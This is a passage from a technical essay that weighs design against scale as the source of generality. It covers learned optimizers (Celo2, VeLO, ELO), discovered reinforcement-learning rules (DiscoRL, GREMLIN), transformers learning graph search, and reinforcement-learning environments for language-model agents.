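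Language modelling and Atari are new task families by ordinary standards, but the inputs Celo2 receives from them may be much less new. Those inputs are statistics about gradients, not words or game screens, and Celo2 divides each one by its typical size within the weight matrix. After this division, gradients from a huge language model may look quite similar to those from a tiny image classifier. If so, the design brought the new tasks closer to the training distribution, which is different from learning to cope with tasks far outside it.

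### Which parts of Celo2 mattered?

In their ablations, Moudgil and colleagues started from a simpler version of Celo2 without orthogonalization and changed one component at a time. They used a language model with 30 million parameters and retuned the step size for each variant.

| Version of the optimizer | Validation loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Default, with 8 units per hidden layer | 3.812 |
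| No task augmentation | 4.417 |
| 4 units per hidden layer | 4.128 |
| 16 units per hidden layer | 3.857 |
| 32 units per hidden layer | 3.869 |
| Learned magnitude for each weight | 3.900 |
| Learned magnitude averaged over each weight matrix | 4.075 |
| No normalization of the output | 3.961 |

The largest loss came from removing task augmentation, a way of getting more varied tasks out of a fixed set. *Celo* (Moudgil, Knyazev and colleagues, 2025), the predecessor of Celo2, describes the method. The program draws a random number $\tau$, divides the network's initial weights by $\tau$, and multiplies the weights by $\tau$ whenever the network runs. The network computes the same function as before but responds differently to training. With $\tau = 100$, the stored weights are a hundredth of their former size, and a given change to a stored weight has a hundred times the effect, so the gradients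 are a hundred times larger. In Celo2, $\tau$ ranged from 0.001 to 1,000.

Counting four tasks therefore understates the variety in Celo2's training distribution. Augmentation reduced the loss by 0.605, about four times the 0.149 reduction from normalizing the output. This is good evidence for the intermediate view that variety matters more than the number of tasks. It also makes it less likely that Celo2 succeeded through architecture alone.

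Increasing the hidden layers from 4 units to 8 helped a lot, but networks with 16 or 32 units did slightly worse than those with 8. The larger networks may have overfitted the four small tasks, as large versions of AdA did when their task pool was small. The differences are small, though, and nobody tested whether the wider networks would have outperformed the 8-unit ones if trained on more tasks.

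Orthogonalization, a step borrowed from Muon, reduced the loss further. Adding it only after meta-training helped, and including it during meta-training helped more. The version without it was also stable when training the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, so Celo2's stability doesn't depend entirely on orthogonalization.

A comparison with Muon itself gives the best estimate of what the learned network contributes. Moudgil and colleagues matched the scaling of updates in the two optimizers, so the only remaining difference was that Muon orthogonalizes ordinary momentum while Celo2 orthogonalizes the learned network's output. On GPT-2, Muon finished with a validation loss of 3.35636 and this version of Celo2 with 3.35588. Celo2 was ahead for most of the run, but the final difference of 0.0005 is too small to mean much. The default version of Celo2 finished slightly behind Muon, at 3.36785. At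 least in this test, most of Celo2's final performance seems to come from its hand-designed parts.

### Does Celo2 show that design matters more than scale?

Celo2 replaces Adam's update rule, while VeLO was supposed to replace both Adam and the person tuning it. Because they solve different problems, Celo2's success doesn't show that VeLO used an enormous amount of compute on something better design could solve in an afternoon.

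Celo2 gets a lot of information from tuning. Its best step size was 0.000464 for the 30-million-parameter language model and 0.00002 for the 1.3-billion-parameter one, a 23-fold difference. VeLO had to make such adjustments during a single run, whereas Celo2's users could try several values and keep the best. On the language models, they also tried three settings of weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step. Trying every combination of seven step sizes and three decay settings would take 21 runs. AdamW needs similar tuning, so comparing Celo2 with AdamW is fair, but comparing it with VeLO is less fair.

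Unlike Celo2, the original Celo learned its own schedule. Its developers first trained the update rule, then froze it and trained a small recurrent network to set the step size. After 24 GPU-hours of training on a small set of tasks, Celo outperformed VeLO and 15 hand-designed optimizers on the varied tasks in its own evaluation. But the *Celo2* paper reports that Celo failed to generalize to large-scale tasks because it learned the schedule as well as the update rule. Celo2 thus generalizes partly because it leaves the schedule, the hardest part, to the user.

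Step sizes are plausibly harder to learn than directions because a direction can be useful on every task if it stays close enough to the gradient, while the right step size depends on the model's size, the noise in the data and the length of training. All three were far outside Celo2's meta-training range when it trained the largest language model. More varied meta-training might teach an optimizer how to adjust the step size for these factors, or a better scaling formula might make learning the step size unnecessary. The published comparisons don't show which of these would work.

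The decisive experiment would also need to vary design and scale separately. VeLO combines one design with very many tasks, and Celo2 combines another with four tasks. Nobody has reported Celo2's results after meta-training on a set as large as VeLO's. Moudgil and colleagues say they deliberately kept meta-training small to limit compute, and they suggest that richer training tasks could improve performance. The *Celo* paper also cites earlier findings by Metz and colleagues that learned optimizers generalized better as meta-training grew. Celo2's results therefore refute the claim that a general update rule requires enormous meta-training, but more meta-training might still help.

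VeLO's trouble with large models doesn't show that either. The cause could be a defect in the design, which is the structural reading. But it could also be a gap in the training distribution, because a meta-training task has to use little enough compute to be run repeatedly, so presumably few of the tasks included models anywhere near 600 million parameters.

### Learning to survive longer runs

A new training method can also improve an old design without adding tasks. In *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization*, Huang, Thérien and colleagues (2026) noticed that meta-training usually starts every run from random weights. As a result, the learned optimizer trains mostly on the first steps and seldom reaches the later ones, where small errors have accumulated.

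Huang and colleagues' method, ELO, saves the state of a run when its loss is lowest, just before it levels off or starts to rise. The next run resumes from a saved state with probability 0.8. This made meta-training unstable because it exposed the optimizer to difficult late stages before it had learned reliable updates. Huang and colleagues solved this by having the optimizer imitate a hand-designed expert at first. Its early loss penalizes differences from the expert's update in direction and, with less weight, in size. The ordinary training loss gradually replaces this penalty so that the learned optimizer can surpass the expert.

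They applied ELO to Celo2 and to an older, simpler optimizer called small_fc. All versions used the same four 8×8 image tasks, and ELO's meta-training took less than seven GPU-hours. The table shows percentage accuracy on ImageNet for a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and a convolutional network (ResNet-50).

| Optimizer | ViT-B/16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 74.0 | 75.8 |
| small_fc | 32.1 | 65.3 |
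| small_fc with ELO | 75.2 | 74.1 |
| Celo2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Celo2 with ELO | 76.4 | 76.1 |

A different training method more than doubled the old optimizer's accuracy on the vision transformer, from 32.1%, without any new tasks. The optimizer hadn't needed more tasks to improve, and its architecture could generalize to such a large network, though the 32.1% alone might have suggested otherwise. This is consistent with the structural reading, which counts the training method as part of the design, but it shows the risk of inferring a limit of the architecture from one training method.

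The learned optimizers also got some of their generality from the expert, the existing optimizer they began by copying. AdamW worked best as the expert for small_fc, while Muon worked best for Celo2, whose architecture already contains Muon's main operation. People had refined both experts' rules over years of use on many kinds of model. A small caveat to the comparison with AdamW is that the learned optimizers did best with stronger data augmentation (random changes to the training images) than AdamW did, and tended to overfit at the setting that worked best for AdamW.

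Huang and colleagues believe that large-scale meta-training is "crucial" for broader generalization, but write that they lacked the computing power for it. They also observed that their optimizers generalized less well across model sizes than strong hand-designed ones. On language models with 30 and 124 million parameters, Celo2 with ELO achieved a lower validation loss than Muon. At 1.3 billion parameters Muon was best, although ELO still improved Celo2 substantially. We would expect this pattern if meta-training on tiny networks left a performance gap that grows with model size. Nobody has yet tested whether more tasks would close that gap. Huang and colleagues think that better rules for adjusting the optimizer to a model's size could also help when the meta-training budget is small.

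### DiscoRL learns what an agent should aim for

Research on learned reinforcement-learning rules provides a more direct test of scale, because one team kept the same general method and added environments. An agent that learns from reward needs a rule for deciding how its network's outputs should change after each experience. DQN, a well-known hand-designed algorithm, trains a network to predict the total future reward from each action. After receiving a reward $r$ and reaching a new state $s'$, it moves its prediction towards

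$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a'),$$

where $Q$ is the network's own prediction for each next action $a'$ and $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less.

DiscoRL replaces such formulas with a network, called the meta-network, that sets the targets. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published the method in *Nature* as *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*. The meta-network starts with random weights, so its targets are useless at first. Many agents train in parallel, each in its own environment, and all use the same meta-network. Each agent outputs action probabilities and some extra predictions that have no assigned meaning. The meta-network takes these outputs and the agent's rewards and computes targets for the outputs. The agent then changes its weights to bring its outputs closer to those targets. Oh and colleagues measure how well the agents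 perform, calculate how changes to the meta-network would have improved their performance, and adjust it accordingly. After this process, which they call discovery, they freeze the meta-network and use it to train new agents from scratch.

This fixes less by hand than Celo2 does. No one programmed the meta-network to predict future reward, for example, and some of the predictions it learned concern large upcoming rewards and how uncertain the agent's future choices will be. But people still chose the meta-network's inputs, the outputs it sets targets for, and the use of gradient descent to move the agent towards those targets. Since the meta-network works from outputs and rewards, it doesn't have to process pixels or text, so the same rule can train agents with different observations and numbers of actions. As with Celo2, the design shields the learned part from much of what is new about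 a task.

Oh and colleagues discovered their first rule, Disco57, on 57 Atari games. A reader's summary, *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), gives its score on those games as 13.86, higher than that of any earlier hand-designed rule. The score is the average of the middle half of the results (the interquartile mean), on a scale where random play is 0 and a human player is 1. Because the rule was discovered on these same games, the result doesn't measure how well it generalizes to new environments.

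Oh and colleagues used their first discovered rule, Disco57, to train agents on two benchmarks outside its training set: ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, and DMLab-30, a set of tasks in three-dimensional worlds. They then added both benchmarks to the training set and discovered a second rule, Disco103, on 103 environments. They tested both rules on Crafter (a survival game), NetHack (a dungeon game) and Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle), which were not in either rule's training set. They describe the discovered rules as better than or competitive with the best existing methods across their benchmarks, and Disco103 as the stronger of the two. They also report that performance improves with the number, diversity and complexity of the environments and with the total amount of experience.

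This is the best evidence for the scale reading among learned optimizers and update rules. The environments changed while the basic design stayed the same, and the final tests remained outside both training sets. But the added environments were more varied and more difficult, not just more Atari games, so the improvement from 57 to 103 environments fits the intermediate view equally well. Two rules are also too few to show whether the error would keep falling towards zero or level off.

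The field's earlier history also supports scale. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Hessel and colleagues, 2020) trained an earlier rule, LPG, only on toy environments, and it achieved some success on Atari. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) reported that rules learned with minimal built-in structure had still not outperformed hand-designed ones. It therefore added structure, starting from a family of algorithms with theoretical guarantees and learning a single component. DiscoRL instead succeeded with a flexible rule, many complex environments and far more computation. What looked like a structural limit in 2022 had therefore been overcome by 2025, though DiscoRL's design and engineering had changed as well.

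### Can randomly generated games replace designed ones?

Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 TPU cores, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), an experiment by an independent researcher. People also had to design all 103 environments, which limits how many more anyone can add. Gaspard tried to avoid this limit by running DiscoRL's discovery method on games made from random neural networks. One network determines how the game's state changes after each of four possible actions, and two others determine the rewards, partly by favouring a randomly generated strategy. The generator could supply unlimited new games, but Gaspard used only 16, chosen from those where a standard algorithm outperformed simple patterns of action.

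On four new games from the same generator, the resulting rule closed an average of 96% of the gap between random play and DQN. Gaspard also tested it on six games designed by people, including Acrobot, in which an agent has to swing a jointed pendulum up to a target height. It beat the untrained rule on all six and closed between 19% and 65% of the gap between that rule and DQN. Gaspard says that the remaining gap could come from too little variety, too little training or both. For example, every generated game gave rewards at each step and ended after 128 steps, so the rule had little training on distant rewards.

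The same experiment tested how far Disco103 generalizes. DQN achieved a higher average score than Disco103 on four of the six designed games. On Breakout, agents trained with Disco103 scored 1.55, barely above the 1.42 of agents trained with an untrained rule, while DQN scored 9.18. Disco103's discovery had included Breakout, but with agents that saw images and had large networks. Gaspard's agents were small, read the game's memory directly, and trained for 4 million steps. Oh and colleagues had found that their rules worked for agents with more parameters and more data than those used in discovery, but Gaspard's agents had less of both. Gaspard's tests used only five agents per game and one learning rate for all the learned rules, and Disco103 might do better after tuning. Still, the results suggest that a rule can be general across games and still depend on the kind of agent it trains.

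Gaspard proposes a further experiment that would train one rule repeatedly on a fixed set of games and another on a constant supply of new ones, for the same total number of steps. If the new games made no difference to performance on the designed tasks, that would be evidence against simply generating more of them. The generator might still be too narrow, so a fair test would also have to include other kinds of games.

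## Can transformers learn search itself, and does size help?

A transformer that has to find a route through a graph must compare the routes itself, without the gradient that points a learned optimizer towards better weights. Graph search is also a good test of scale, because a program can generate as many problems as needed and control how far ahead the solver has to look in each one.

In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on problems of this kind to find out why large language models often fail at search. The researchers asked whether the cause was too little data, too few parameters or the architecture.

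### Finding the next step towards a goal

Each problem lists the one-way connections (edges) between numbered points (vertices) in random order, then names a start and a goal. The graph has no cycles, and at least one path leads from the start to the goal. The model must output the next vertex on such a path. Simple proofs have the same form, since a fact like "mammals have fur" works as an edge and a proof is a path from the premise to the conclusion. When Saparov and colleagues rewrote the problems as English sentences, training behavior was similar.

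The difficulty of a problem depends on its lookahead, which is the number of steps a solver must search before it can tell the right next move from a wrong one. If $P$ is the path to the goal and the $S_i$ are the other paths that leave the start without meeting $P$ again, the lookahead is

$$L = \min\{|P|,\ \max_i |S_i|\}.$$

Suppose the goal is ten steps away and the only wrong turn leads to a dead end after two. The lookahead is two, because after searching two steps the solver can rule out the wrong turn without having found the goal. If the wrong turn also continues for ten steps, the lookahead is ten.

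Saparov and colleagues compared three training distributions. The "naive" distribution places edges at random. Most of its problems have a lookahead of one or two, and larger lookaheads become exponentially rarer. The "star" distribution puts the start at the centre of several straight spokes, with the goal at the end of one of them. The "balanced" distribution makes every lookahead equally common and removes clues that would let a network avoid searching. For example, if its generator only built branches outwards from the start, the start would be the only vertex with no incoming edges, so the generator also adds a chain of vertices leading into the start and extra vertices with varying numbers of connections.

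They trained a separate six-layer transformer on each distribution, using 883 million examples each time and graphs of up to 41 vertices. The network trained on naive graphs did badly at larger lookaheads, including some, such as five, that had occasionally appeared in training. The one trained on stars did reasonably well on balanced graphs but worse on naive ones. The one trained on balanced graphs was nearly perfect on all three distributions. Because the architecture and the number of examples were the same each time, the results are strong evidence for the intermediate view.

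Another network, trained on balanced graphs with lookaheads of at most 12, also succeeded at 13 and 14 but failed beyond that, although its input had room for lookaheads up to 20. So even with well-chosen training graphs, the network generalized only slightly to larger lookaheads within the same task family.

### How the trained network searches

To find out what the networks had learned, Saparov and colleagues changed attention weights and parts of the input one at a time and recorded which changes affected the answer. From 2,000 test problems, they reconstructed a method they call path-merging. For each vertex, the network stores a set of vertices reachable from it. In each layer, the network looks up a vertex at the edge of that set and adds that vertex's set to the first.

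The table shows this for a chain of nine vertices, 1 → 2 → … → 9, assuming every merge uses the largest sets available.

| Stage | Set for vertex 1 | Set for vertex 3 | Set for vertex 5 | Steps covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edges read | 1–2 | 3–4 | 5–6 | 1 |
| One merge | 1–3 | 3–5 | 5–7 | 2 |
| Two merges | 1–5 | 3–7 | 5–9 | 4 |
| Three merges | 1–9 | 3–9 | 5–9 | 8 |

In the last merge, the network looks up vertex 5 because it is the farthest vertex in vertex 1's set. Vertex 5's set already extends to 9, so vertex 1's set now does too. After $m$ merges, the sets cover $2^m$ steps, so three merges are enough to cross this chain, which would take eight layers at one edge per layer. In a branching graph, the network does this for all the vertices at once, and the correct next vertex is the one whose set contains the goal.

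This counts as learned search because the network compares possible moves by a criterion and a user can retarget it to any start and goal. But it is general only across problems about which vertices connect to which.

The method also helps explain why the network trained on lookaheads up to 12 failed beyond 14. Another trained network searched backwards from the goal. Each vertex's position gathered information from one step back in the first two layers, two steps back in the third and four in the fourth. If that doubling continued, six layers would cover 32 steps, so the network probably had enough layers for a lookahead of 20. But many merges didn't use the largest sets available. Saparov and colleagues point out that training didn't require the network to use them, since it had more layers than its training problems needed.

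### How far a fixed number of layers can reach

Even with perfect merging, a network with a fixed number of layers can search only a limited distance. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025) report in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* that standard transformers of fixed depth can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length, where a gate can check whether most of its inputs are on. Complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that deciding whether a directed graph has a path from one given node to another is outside this class.

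The limit disappears if the number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input length. A path of about a thousand steps takes 10 merges, and one of about a million takes only 20.

Ye and colleagues found an exact limit for the Disentangled Transformer, a simplified architecture in which each layer's output stays separate from the earlier ones. The network had to identify which pairs of vertices in an undirected graph, where edges work in both directions, have a path between them. With $L$ layers, it can classify every pair correctly if no two connected vertices are more than $3^L$ steps apart. If its weights are non-negative, it fails on at least one graph in which two connected vertices are $3^L + 1$ steps apart.

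The distance triples instead of doubling because attention can both connect two vertices and copy information between them in one layer. Suppose the network stores, for each vertex, the set of vertices within $r$ steps. Attention can connect two vertices if their sets overlap, which can happen at a distance of up to $2r$. It then copies the second vertex's set, which extends another $r$ steps, for a total of $3r$. Starting from single edges, two layers can reach nine steps and three can reach 27. In experiments, trained networks with two and three layers were at least 99% accurate up to those distances and unreliable beyond them.

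A network may still not learn a method that its layers could carry out. Ye and colleagues trained standard two-layer transformers on random graphs with 20 vertices, and the networks were almost perfect on new random graphs. On graphs made of two separate chains of ten vertices, however, the share of graphs where the networks got every pair of vertices right fell nearly to zero. The longest path in those graphs is nine steps, which is within the two-layer limit. Adding layers and adjusting the training settings didn't help.

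The networks had learned a shortcut based on how many edges each vertex has. In a random graph, two vertices with many edges are usually connected. Ye and colleagues trace the shortcut to training graphs with connected vertices more than nine steps apart. A two-layer network can't find such long paths, so it can reduce its loss on these graphs only by guessing from the number of edges. When the researchers removed those graphs from training, the same standard architecture generalized to the chains. It also did better on pairs of cliques, which are groups of vertices that are all joined to each other by edges.

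A network also did worse when its training graphs lacked the longest paths it could handle. A one-layer network can handle paths of three steps, but it failed on them when its training graphs had no paths longer than two. This may be why adding layers did not help on the chains. A three-layer network can handle longer paths than any in a 20-vertex graph, but random graphs contain few long paths for it to learn from.

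These results are evidence that training on more varied tasks does not always help. The networks became more general when the researchers removed some of the hardest tasks, because the loss on those tasks rewarded a shortcut. A deeper network might learn the correct method from the same hard graphs, but the training problems would then have to become harder as the network got deeper.

The depth limit is only partly structural. It holds at any width and for any amount of data, but adding layers raises it exponentially, and large models already have many layers. The limit rules out perfect search over arbitrarily long paths in a single pass through the network, but it doesn't explain why a network with enough layers fails to learn.

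### Larger graphs and wider networks

Saparov and colleagues tested this second kind of failure by making the graphs larger. At each graph size, they trained 14 copies of the same eight-layer network, with a width of 16, from different random starting weights on 236 million examples. As the graphs grew, the share of copies that learned the training distribution (at least 99.5% accuracy) fell almost to zero. Eight layers of doubling should be enough for these graphs, so lack of depth probably wasn't the cause.

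Saparov and colleagues then fixed the maximum graph size at 31 vertices and varied the width. Wider networks reached a plateau in the loss sooner, but a network's size had no clear relation to the amount of training it needed to get past the plateau and solve the task. Decoder-only transformers, which are closer in design to current language models, gave the same results. The researchers conclude that making transformers larger will not lead to robust search under standard training.

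This is evidence against the scale reading, but Saparov and colleagues' conclusion goes further than their experiments. All the networks were tiny by the standards of language models, and each was trained from scratch on a single task. Saparov and colleagues say that much larger models might learn to search. They also suggest curriculum learning, in which the problems become harder during training, and looped transformers like those in the COGITAO tests.

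The results also don't show the error floor that the structural reading predicts. On larger graphs, a few copies still learned the task while others with the same design did not. The chance that a run would fail within a fixed amount of training increased with graph size. Some of the failed runs might have succeeded with longer training, as Kirsch and colleagues suspected of their transformers that were still on a plateau. But if the training needed grows very quickly with graph size, the effect in practice could be much like a ceiling.

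The more recent theory doesn't settle whether size helps, because it also concerns small networks. Ye and colleagues improved generalization by changing the training graphs, which agrees with the comparison of naive and balanced distributions. They did not repeat the width experiment with much larger models.

### Letting the network write down its search

A transformer can avoid the depth limit by writing intermediate steps. Each time it writes a step, it runs all its layers again with that step in its input. In principle, a transformer that writes enough steps can carry out any computation.

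Depth-first search is one way to write out the steps of a graph search. The solver moves to an unvisited neighbour if there is one and otherwise goes back to the vertex it came from. It never has to decide in advance which branch is correct, because it can back out of a wrong one. However, it may visit most of the graph, taking up to $2(N-1)$ moves for $N$ vertices, since it can enter and leave each vertex other than the start once. This is practical for a graph that fits in the input, but not for a puzzle with billions of possible positions.

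Ma and Sojoudi (2026), in *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search*, prove that a transformer needs only two layers to do depth-first search on any directed graph of a given size. The first layer copies information from each token to the next, so the network can recognise edges and past moves. In the second layer, one attention head (a separate attention calculation) gives a high score to neighbours of the current vertex and cancels the score of any already visited. Another head gives a lower score to the vertex the search came from, so the network goes back only when no unvisited neighbour is left. A single layer could do this on dense graphs only if its size grew with the square of the number of vertices, while the size of the two-layer network grows only slightly faster than the number of vertices. Network size here means the number of heads times the width times the numerical precision.

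More layers let the network look ahead before each move. In Ma and Sojoudi's construction, a network with $k \ge 3$ layers can check for the goal within

$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

steps, which is three steps for four layers and 129 for ten. Depth and written steps can therefore partly replace each other. A deeper network may avoid some wrong branches that a shallower one would have to explore in writing, although Ma and Sojoudi don't claim that it always writes fewer steps.

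They also prove that gradient descent can find the two-layer solution. The network trained only on relabelled copies of one graph, yet it learned to search every directed graph with the same number of vertices. In an experiment with 16 vertices, they tested it on 64,325 search positions from 300 random graphs, and it eventually chose a valid move in all of them. The hardest positions, where the current vertex had an edge back to the vertex the search had come from, took about 500 times as much training as the others. The average loss can be low for a long time while the network still fails on such cases, as in Li and Teng's worst-case example.

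But Ma and Sojoudi built most of the search procedure into this network. They fixed the first layer and the rules for what each head adds or subtracts, and chose starting weights with a helpful structure. The network only had to learn which tokens each head should attend to. As with Celo2, a well-chosen design allowed wide generalization within one family of tasks from a very narrow training set. The theorem doesn't cover a transformer that has to learn all its weights from ordinary data.

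Saparov and colleagues trained their networks in full and found that writing out the steps helped less. They gave each network a graph and part of a depth-first search, and it had to predict the next vertex. Three layers were enough to learn this at every graph size they tested, which agrees with the theory, but larger graphs made learning harder. On graphs of up to 35 vertices, larger networks learned from fewer examples but needed more computation in total, because each example took more.

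Learning from fewer examples is a benefit of size if data are limited and computation is plentiful. Saparov and colleagues measured size's benefit in computation and saw no advantage.

They also split each step in two. The network first selected a visited vertex with an unexplored neighbour, then named that neighbour. On large graphs, it selected vertices well but named neighbours poorly, though naming one requires little more than finding the right edge in the list. Wider networks did not learn this task more easily either. Much of the remaining difficulty may therefore lie in retrieving an edge from a long list, which is simpler than search but necessary for it.

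### Reasoning models on long paths

Reasoning models are language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to work through a problem in writing before answering. They are far larger than the networks in these experiments, so they provide a test of the objection about size. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, 2025) tested two reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini, and two ordinary language models, V3 and GPT-4o. They also ran OpenAI's larger o3 on a small part of the test.

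On an existing benchmark of graph problems, o3-mini scored 99% and R1 scored 96%, compared with 79% for V3 and 75% for GPT-4o. But the graphs in the benchmark's hardest category had so many edges that their average lookahead was below two. Rameshkumar and colleagues therefore generated problems with lookaheads from 2 to 800 and with 2, 4, 8 or 16 branches at the start. They usually used ten problems for each combination, and a model had to give a complete valid path.

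The reasoning models stayed accurate at larger lookaheads than the ordinary ones, but their accuracy dropped sharply at lookaheads of roughly 100 to 200, or at smaller lookaheads when there were more branches, and then fell to zero or near zero. At lookaheads of 300 and 512, o3 solved 10% of the problems with two branches and none of those with more.

Rameshkumar and colleagues wrote the same graphs as facts in English and asked R1 and o3 for only the next step of a proof. The models began to fail at lookaheads between 10 and 64. Accuracy settled near one half with two branches and near one quarter with four, so the models were probably guessing.

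Token limits were not the main cause of the reasoning models' failures. R1 and o3-mini rarely reached their limits, and they tended to write less as the lookahead grew. V3 and GPT-4o did reach theirs, so the limits may partly explain their failures. In a few of the very largest problems, the service refused the request, and Rameshkumar and colleagues did not count those refusals as errors. The reasoning models could still have stopped too early, and the experiments don't show how well they would have done if forced to continue.

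The models also probably had a search procedure. Rameshkumar and colleagues read R1's written reasoning for 20 failures in which it had reported that no path existed. R1 had missed an edge at an intermediate step in 15 of them, overlooked a branch at the start in five, and invented an edge in two. After the mistake, the rest of the search was usually consistent. In another 20 failures, where R1 had given an incorrect path, it invented edges more often, in 16 cases.

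The models also failed on long chains with no branches, where there is nothing to search. All the models were nearly perfect when the prompt listed a chain's edges in path order. These results suggest that the models had a reasonable procedure but couldn't reliably find the next edge in a long, shuffled list, as with the small networks that failed to name a neighbour.

Errors of this kind compound, as in the earlier example of a 5,000-step task. A model that finds the right edge 99% of the time completes ten steps about 90% of the time but 300 steps only about 5%, so accuracy can fall sharply on long paths even if each step stays equally reliable. Better retrieval, or checking each edge before using it, would move the drop to larger lookaheads without changing how the model searches. Both could plausibly come from scale, better training or a better harness.

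Rameshkumar and colleagues argue that the models remain limited by the complexity of the problems in their training data. The developers have not published those data, so the argument relies on a comparison with public collections. In large knowledge graphs, a lookahead of 100 is around the 99th percentile, so the models fail roughly where real examples become rare. In a collection of mathematical proofs, 32 lines is only the 75th percentile, but a line of a proof is a poor proxy for a step of lookahead. The correlation fits the argument, but accumulating errors would also make the models fail at large lookaheads, whatever the training data contained.

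Rameshkumar and colleagues tested model versions dating from August 2024 to May 2025. Newer models have since replaced them, so the exact lookaheads at which the tested models failed are a poor guide to current systems. The models also had to answer in text. A model with a programming tool could write a standard search algorithm in a few lines and run it on the list of edges, but this would test whether it can recognise the problem, not whether it can search.

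### Repeated computation without written steps

Changing the architecture can also give a network more steps of computation. In latent reasoning, the network feeds its final internal vector back in as the next input at each step, instead of turning it into a word first. The vector can carry much more information than one word.

In *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) compared five versions of a small four-layer transformer. Each problem gave a graph as a list of statements, a starting vertex and two candidate vertices, and the model had to pick the candidate that could be reached from the start. Cheng and Zhang trained all five versions on the same 400,000 problems with paths of three to six steps, then tested them on paths of seven to twelve steps.

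| Version | What it does before answering | Result on longer paths | Shortcut found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Nothing | Clearly below the latent versions | Incoming edges of the candidates |
| Pause-token | Processes six identical filler tokens | Clearly below the latent versions | Incoming edges of the candidates |
| Chain-of-thought | Writes out the shortest path | Lowest accuracy | Edges of the start's neighbours |
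| Full-latent | Produces six internal vectors and can reread the problem | Second-highest accuracy | Little effect |
| Bottleneck-latent | Produces six internal vectors and answers from them alone | Highest accuracy | Little effect |

Both latent versions were nearly perfect on paths of the trained lengths, the pause-token version was close behind, and chain-of-thought also did well overall. Tests on those lengths alone would therefore have shown little of the difference between them.

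The shortcuts came from the training graphs, where correct candidates tended to have fewer incoming edges than incorrect ones. To test which versions used this clue, Cheng and Zhang redirected a few irrelevant edges so that the correct candidate had more incoming edges, without changing the answer. Accuracy fell substantially for the direct and pause-token versions but much less for the latent ones. The chain-of-thought version instead tended to step first to neighbours with few incoming and many outgoing edges, and it often went wrong when that pattern reversed.

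Cheng and Zhang looked inside the latent versions for the sets of vertices exactly one step from the start, two steps from it, and so on. Early internal vectors corresponded best to the nearest sets and later vectors to more distant ones, most consistently in the bottleneck version. The network learned this order from the final answers alone, without training on intermediate steps.

This correspondence doesn't prove that the network uses the sets, so they also tested this by intervening. They made pairs of problems that differed only in two swapped connections at a chosen depth, which reversed the correct answer. They then copied an internal vector from the run on one problem into the run on the other. When the swap was near the start, copying an early vector could reverse the network's answer, but for deeper swaps only later vectors had this effect. The pattern was clear in the bottleneck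 version, weaker in the full-latent one and absent in the pause-token version.

Eight of the bottleneck version's 20 attention heads and feed-forward blocks were enough to reproduce most of its behaviour. On the longer paths, this reduced network matched the full one 90.9% of the time, compared with 52.7% when those eight parts were removed instead. One attention head finds the statements whose left-hand sides match the vertices reached so far and retrieves their right-hand sides. A feed-forward block then helps to update the internal vector for the next round. Like path-merging, the process expands sets of reachable vertices, but it uses the same layers each time. Six vectors were enough for twelve steps, so each round must cover more than one step on average. Using five or seven vectors hardly changed the accuracy.

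The five versions had the same data and nearly the same network, so their results are good evidence that the design affects how far search generalizes. These results fit the structural reading better than the width experiments do, since changing the design improved performance in a new region of the task family without new tasks. But the other versions might also have improved with more training problems or larger networks. Cheng and Zhang did not test this, and they caution that their conclusions come from small models on one artificial task.

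The training data also favoured shortcuts that the balanced distribution would have removed. Saparov and colleagues showed that an ordinary transformer can learn to search when trained on suitable graphs, so recurrence isn't the only remedy. The longer test graphs also came from a different generator, so some of the drop in accuracy may be due to their structure rather than their length.

The poor result for chain-of-thought is also weak evidence against written steps in general. Cheng and Zhang trained that version only on shortest paths, which contain no wrong turns or backtracking. The model had to choose the correct first step before writing anything, so it still needed to do the whole search in a single pass. Training on depth-first searches would have removed that requirement.

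The latent versions also ran their four layers at least six times in sequence, which gave them much more depth than the direct version. A fairer comparison would include an ordinary transformer with 24 layers, trained on graphs without the misleading edge counts.

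## Does reinforcement learning on many environments make language models general?

The small transformers in the graph experiments started from random weights and trained on one family of problems. Developers pretrain language models on an enormous amount of text, then train them with reinforcement learning in many environments. This makes language models much stronger candidates for a general learned search, but also makes it harder to tell which part of the training produced any generality.

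### What an environment contains

WebShop, a simulated online shop, is a typical environment. The agent receives a task, such as a request for a product with certain features. It has tools for searching and clicking, and the simulator's rules determine which page comes next. When the agent buys something, a program checks the purchase against the request and returns a reward. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents*, a position paper by Zhang, Kong and colleagues, defines an environment as a set of rules that a computer can run:

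$$\mathcal{E} = (\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, T, \mathcal{O}, \Omega, \mathcal{Y}).$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ contains the states the shop can be in, $\mathcal{A}$ the available actions, and $T$ the changes each action causes. The agent doesn't see the whole state, so $\Omega$ determines which of the possible observations $\mathcal{O}$ it receives. $\mathcal{Y}$ is the feedback, including any reward. A task adds a goal, constraints, a starting point and a test of success.

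Many developers train agents with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same task. If attempt $i$ earns a reward $R_i$, its advantage is usually

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}.$$

Training makes the actions in attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the actions in attempts with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight attempts at a task succeed and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the successes have an advantage of about 1.73 and the failures about −0.58. If all eight earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task.

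In a single environment, a model can do well with a fixed routine, such as searching for a product's name and opening the first result. No such routine works in every environment, so training on many environments should favour reading the tool descriptions, trying things and adjusting to the responses. Such training is meta-training in practice, with each attempt as an inner loop.

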